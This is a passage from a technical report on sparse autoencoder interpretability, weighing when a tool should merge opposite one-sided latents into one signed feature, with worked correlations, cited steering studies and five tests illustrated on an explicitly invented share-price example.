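| A random direction of the same length, up or down | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two nearly opposite one-sided latents, driven in opposition | −0.38 to −0.71 |

Setting the sign-aware latents to intermediate values mostly produced intermediate effects, and the edits had little effect on the model's general ability to predict text. Not every direction gives this result, since pushing the model either way along a random direction mostly disrupted it, and the disruption was similar both ways.

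An exactly antipodal pair of one-sided latents can do anything that a signed latent can. Adding 3 to a latent that writes along −d changes the activations by −3d, as does subtracting 3 from a signed latent that writes along d, so the two methods would produce the same output and get the same score. Since the pairs in this experiment scored low, they must have differed from exact opposites, or the researchers must have pushed the two latents by very different amounts.

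The first explanation is likely, because the researchers paired each latent with the most nearly opposite one available, and close opposites are rare among sparse latents. The pairs also scored similarly to random directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating a latent and its closest available match as one signed axis. This conclusion does not apply to the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, most of which have a nearly exact opposite.

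A high score also does not establish that the model treats zero as a neutral point, since a latent that tracks a token's position in the text could score just as highly. The interventions show that an experimenter can use a signed latent to control the model in two directions, but the audit shows that those directions seldom correspond to opposite concepts the judges could name.

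## When a tool should merge two features before judging a model

An interpretability tool needs a policy for opposite features before it can describe a model, count its features or test them. It can merge every opposite pair, describe the two sides separately, or merge only the pairs that pass a test. There is a good argument for each policy, and each risks a different kind of error.

### The case for each policy

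The argument for merging by default is that a coefficient in the residual stream can take either sign, so if the model stores one number, the SAE created the pair of one-sided latents. Zhu and colleagues add that a non-negative dictionary may lose one side of an axis entirely instead of splitting it. They also cite word vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", so a single difference between meanings can work in both directions.

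Merging also loses no numerical information if the two latents are never active together. In that case, the merged coefficient is x = f₊ − f₋, so f₊ = max(x, 0) and f₋ = max(−x, 0).

Some comparisons would be unfair without merging. To score one-sided SAEs on synthetic signed quantities, Wieciech and colleagues found the latent best aligned with each quantity's direction and the one best aligned with the opposite direction, then subtracted the second activation from the first. If they had scored one latent at a time, even an SAE with two latents per quantity would have seemed to miss half of each quantity.

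Studies of neurons often describe positive and negative activations separately, and the structure of gated neurons supports this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the strong activations of these neurons fall into positive and negative groups of about equal size. The gate is open in both groups, and within each group the neuron responds selectively to a single input direction.

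The formula for a gated neuron implies that those two input directions are usually not opposites. With the gate well open, the activation is close to g × u, so a small change Δh in the input changes it by about

u (gate · Δh) + g (up · Δh)

The activation rises fastest along gate + up when g = 3 and u = 3, and falls fastest along gate − up when g = 3 and u = −3. The neuron produces exactly opposite outputs at these two poles from inputs that are not opposites. If the gate and up vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine of 0.

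Even one pole can need several descriptions. Avrahamy and colleagues described the separate components in neurons' weights, then tested whether new examples that fitted each description activated the neuron more strongly than neutral examples did. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 per cent of the components passed, compared with 49 per cent for the better of two SAE-based methods. A tool that keeps descriptions separate can still combine them later, whereas splitting a merged label requires going back to the texts.

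A tool should test first because whether a latent uses both signs depends heavily on how researchers trained the SAE. Wieciech and colleagues trained two kinds of signed SAE, AbsTopK and sign-aware, with 16,384 latents each, on the same activations from Pythia's MLP output. By their measure, the two signs were fairly balanced in 94.5 per cent of the working AbsTopK latents but in only 6 per cent of the sign-aware ones. Training also pairs whichever features are most anticorrelated in the data, whether or not people regard them as opposites.

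Testing takes time, but the number of candidates may be manageable, since close opposites were rare in the LessWrong search of Gemma 2 2B.

### Errors from keeping the halves apart

A tool that ignores negative values can report that a quantity is absent when it is strongly negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) documents this error. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues studied a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated it from 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but only one ended with the corrigible answer. The vector was the average difference between the two prompts' activations at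 the answer token in layer 14.

Such a vector should have negative components. If a latent has an activation of 1 on the corrigible prompts and 4 on the others, its coefficient in the difference should be −3, but a standard SAE cannot output negative coefficients. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the non-corrigible ones, and the SAE set them to 0.00 in the steering vector. This percentage measures how many latents the SAE leaves out, but not how much they matter, since about half would be more active on the non-corrigible prompts if the differences were only noise.

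A negative component along one latent's direction can also appear as a positive component along another's. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 3517. If a steering vector contains −5 units of latent 14004's direction, that component's projection on latent 3517's direction is −5 × −0.82 = 4.1. The SAE's decomposition of the steering vector therefore included latent 3517, even though that latent was rarely active on either set of prompts.

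The tool only needed to allow latent 14004 to have a negative coefficient. Merging it with latent 3517 would not have fixed the problem, because that would have treated the two as opposites based only on their geometry.

Mayne and colleagues found a second problem, unrelated to merging. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the SAE's biases dominated the result. Latent 4888 had the highest value for the steering vector, 95.04, but its value for a vector of zeros was still 89.06. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along this latent's direction, and the SAE learned a bias of 86.20 to offset it. The steering vector lacks that component because it is made by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's, but the SAE still adds the bias. Lengthening the steering vector does not restore the missing component. A signed dictionary with biases could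 have the same problem.

One suggestion is to run the SAE on each prompt separately and then subtract one set of latent activations from the other. This keeps the inputs within the range the SAE learned from and allows negative differences without merging latents. The method was untested when proposed, and using the SAE twice could increase the effect of reconstruction errors.

A tool that treats paired latents separately can also count one change twice. If finetuning makes a model more favourable towards a product, the favourable latent becomes more active and the hostile one less active, so a list of the latents that changed most would include both.

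Switching off only one latent in a pair causes another error. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, setting the positive latent to zero leaves 31 per cent of the variance and moves the average from 0 to −0.25. This removes part of the signal and also pushes the model towards the negative pole, and either effect could explain a change in its behaviour.

### Errors from merging

The main risk of merging is that one label will cover two unrelated features, and the blinded audit by Wieciech and colleagues suggests this would happen often.

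Merging can also hide a difference in how well a tool measures positive and negative values. In the synthetic data that Wieciech and colleagues built, the two followed different distributions. For each sign, they calculated the factor that would best scale an SAE's estimates to the true values. For a one-sided SAE with too few latents, this factor differed from the ideal value of 1 by an average of 0.44 for positive values and 1.05 for negative ones. A single factor for the whole range would have hidden this gap, so a tool that merges latents should still check each sign separately.

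A merged coefficient can even make an effect disappear if a later part of the model uses the size of x but not its sign, as an idealized complex cell does. With x again spread evenly between −1 and 1, these are the correlations with |x|:

| Measurement | Correlation with \|x\| |
|---|---|
| Positive half, f₊ | 0.45 |
| Negative half, f₋ | 0.45 |
| Merged coefficient, f₊ − f₋ | 0 |
| Sum, f₊ + f₋ | 1 |

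The merged coefficient x has no correlation with |x| because large values of |x| occur equally often at both ends of its range. Someone who tested only x would conclude that the quantity had no effect. Reporting |x| alongside x avoids this mistake.

Even a correct merge can have the wrong name, as happened with the "red–green" cells of the visual system.

### Why correlation is a poor way to find pairs

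The correlation between the two halves of a signed quantity usually isn't close to −1, because each half is rectified and stays at zero while the other varies.

Since one half is always zero, the product f₊f₋ is always zero, and the covariance is −E[f₊]E[f₋], where E means the average. If x is symmetric around zero, both halves have the same average m and the same average square s. The variance of each is s − m², so their correlation is

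r = −m² / (s − m²)

For x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability density is ½, which gives

m = ∫₀¹ ½x dx = 1/4  and  s = ∫₀¹ ½x² dx = 1/6

r = −(1/16) / (1/6 − 1/16) = −(1/16) / (5/48) = −0.6

Now suppose that x is 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, −1 on another 1 per cent and 0 on the rest. Each half is 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, so m and s are both 0.01:

r = −0.0001 / (0.01 − 0.0001) = −1/99 ≈ −0.01

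| Distribution of x | Correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1, equally often | −1 |
| Even spread from −1 to 1 | −0.6 |
| Bell curve centred on zero | −0.47 |
| +1 or −1 on 2% of tokens, otherwise 0 | −0.01 |

A search for strong negative correlations would miss the last pair, although it is a perfect split of one quantity. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because any two features that are each present with strength 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, and never on the same token, also have a correlation of −1/99, whatever they represent.

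Correlating the latents' inputs before the ReLU has the opposite problem. If the two encoder directions are exactly opposite, the correlation is always −1, even if the features are unrelated.

### Five tests for a candidate pair

There is no standard procedure for deciding when to merge two features, but five tests can be ordered from least to most demanding. Published studies have used some of these tests separately, but their order here and the interpretation of each result are this report's synthesis.

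Suppose an SAE has a latent A that is active on news of rising share prices and a latent B that is active on news of falling share prices. All results for this pair are invented.

#### Opposite directions

The two features' encoder directions should have a cosine close to −1, and so should their decoder directions. For A and B, these cosines are −0.96 and −0.98. Sun and colleagues applied this test to whole dictionaries.

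Two latents that pass the test point in opposite directions, but they could represent a signed quantity, a one-way quantity that the SAE has split, or two unrelated features. The test only removes pairs that do not lie along the same line, such as latents 14004 and 3517. A pair that fails could still encode a signed quantity, because the difference between two latents at right angles could represent one.

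#### Rarely active together

Features A and B are each active on 1 per cent of tokens. If they were independent, they would be active together on about 100 tokens in a million, but the actual count is 0.

This result is less informative than it looks, because two latents that read opposite directions can hardly ever be active together unless their biases are unusually large. An input that raises one lowers the other. Even if the latents represented two unrelated features that occurred together, the features would cancel instead of activating both latents. A researcher therefore also has to ask people who cannot see the activations whether both latents' descriptions ever apply at the same token in the texts.

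One test for merging two features is whether the things they represent occur together in the same text. A rise and a fall in a share price almost never do, because the price cannot both rise and fall over the same period. Features for contracts and recipes would fail the test, since a text can contain both. Features for French and German would probably pass, so the test excludes only unrelated features that can occur together. Researchers have compared the activations of real pairs, but nobody seems to have checked the texts this way.

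The texts should come from several sources, because relationships between latents can change with the data. Dorrell derived a condition on how the latents of an ideal SAE can overlap and tested it on an SAE trained on English web pages. About 3,700 latents satisfied the condition in every pairwise comparison on that kind of text, but some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that represented islands and beaches in web pages was active inside nested indentation in code.

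#### One projection that predicts both sides through zero

Projecting the activations onto A's decoder direction gives a single signed number and keeps small values that the SAE would set to zero. The researcher compares this number with an independent measure of the quantity, here the price change stated in the text.

| Stated price change | −8% | −2% | 0% | +2% | +8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
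| Average projection | −3.9 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A line fitted only to the rises and the unchanged prices has a slope of about 0.5 per percentage point. It predicts −4 and −1 for the falls, close to the actual values, so one scale describes both rises and falls.

The researcher should choose the neutral cases in advance rather than rely on the SAE's own zero. Dorrell showed that, when reconstruction is nearly perfect, the best bias is the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The SAE's zero can therefore move when the mix of texts changes, even though an unchanged price is still neutral.

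This test can exclude a one-way quantity that the SAE has split in two. A token's position in a text, for example, would also give a straight line, but no position is neutral the way an unchanged price is. Sun and colleagues used projections to find position latents, and Wieciech and colleagues compared both halves with known values in synthetic data. Neither study tested a real pair of latents against neutral texts.

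#### A later reader that takes the difference

A reader is any later part of the model that responds to the line. Because the decoder directions are opposite, every linear reader automatically receives a multiple of f₊ − f₋. The useful evidence is how the reader's response changes as x moves from negative to positive.

| What the reader uses | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference | −2 | 0 | 2 |
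| One side only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The size | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A gated neuron's weights give a quick first check of how it handles the pair. If the pair's direction matches the up vector, the neuron can pass on both signs while its gate is open, but if the direction matches the gate vector, the neuron mostly cuts off one sign.

Suppose 40 neurons in later layers respond strongly to the line shared by features A and B. Of these, 28 use the difference between A and B, 7 use only one of the two features, and 5 use the size of the difference, |x|, regardless of sign. Most of the evidence favours a signed quantity, but the five neurons that use the size are a reason to report |x| as well.

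This test can exclude unrelated features even if they never occur together. If a model represents French and German on opposite sides of one line, it has to rectify each side separately to tell them apart, so most components that read the line would use only one side. The test is the least developed of the five. Sun and colleagues found that the final normalization step reads the pair that affects the model's confidence, but they did not measure how that step responds to each sign.

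#### Graded and opposite effects

In the final test, the researcher sets the coefficient to several values and observes the model's behaviour. For example, the model might continue a neutral opening such as "The company's shares", and a second model could classify the continuations.

| Coefficient | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises | 4% | 12% | 33% | 57% | 82% |
| Price falls | 80% | 55% | 31% | 11% | 3% |
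| Price changes sharply | 61% | 38% | 22% | 37% | 63% |

The first two rows keep changing as the coefficient passes through zero, as they should for a signed quantity. If the features were unrelated, each effect would largely stop at zero. For example, moving the coefficient from 0 to −4 would add recipes to the text but have little further effect on contracts. The third row depends on the size of the coefficient, which is consistent with the five neurons that use |x|.

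Wieciech and colleagues ran the most thorough version of this test. The average rank correlation between a latent's value and its effect on the output ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across sites. Sun and colleagues pushed pairs towards each pole at only one strength, so they tested whether the effects were opposite but not whether they were graded.

Steering is not enough without the earlier tests, because a latent can produce a feature that it never detects, as Bal found.

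### Acting on the results

| Test | Reading it can exclude | Use in published work |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | none | Sun and colleagues, on whole dictionaries |
| Rarely active together | unrelated features that can occur together | activations only, not texts |
| One projection through zero | a one-way quantity split by the SAE | partly, by Sun and colleagues and Wieciech and colleagues |
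| A reader that takes the difference | unrelated features, even if they never occur together | one reader identified, by Sun and colleagues |
| Graded and opposite effects | unrelated features | Wieciech and colleagues; at one strength, Sun and colleagues |

A and B pass all five tests, so the tool should merge them, label the result "change in share price" and report its size and sign. No published study seems to have run the whole sequence on a real pair.

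A tool should usually still merge a pair that fails only the test for a neutral zero, because the decision to merge depends mainly on ruling out unrelated features. For example, two latents for early and late positions in a text describe one variable, which a single coefficient represents better than two features do. The failed test does affect the label, which should be "position in the text" and should not imply that the middle is neutral or that early is the negative of late.

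When there is no time for all five tests, a tool can merge the two features' numbers but keep their descriptions separate. This preserves the sign without claiming that the features have opposite meanings. For an ablation, the researcher can remove A alone, B alone and then the whole line. If removing only A changes how the model writes about contracts and removing only B changes how it writes about recipes, the two features should stay separate.
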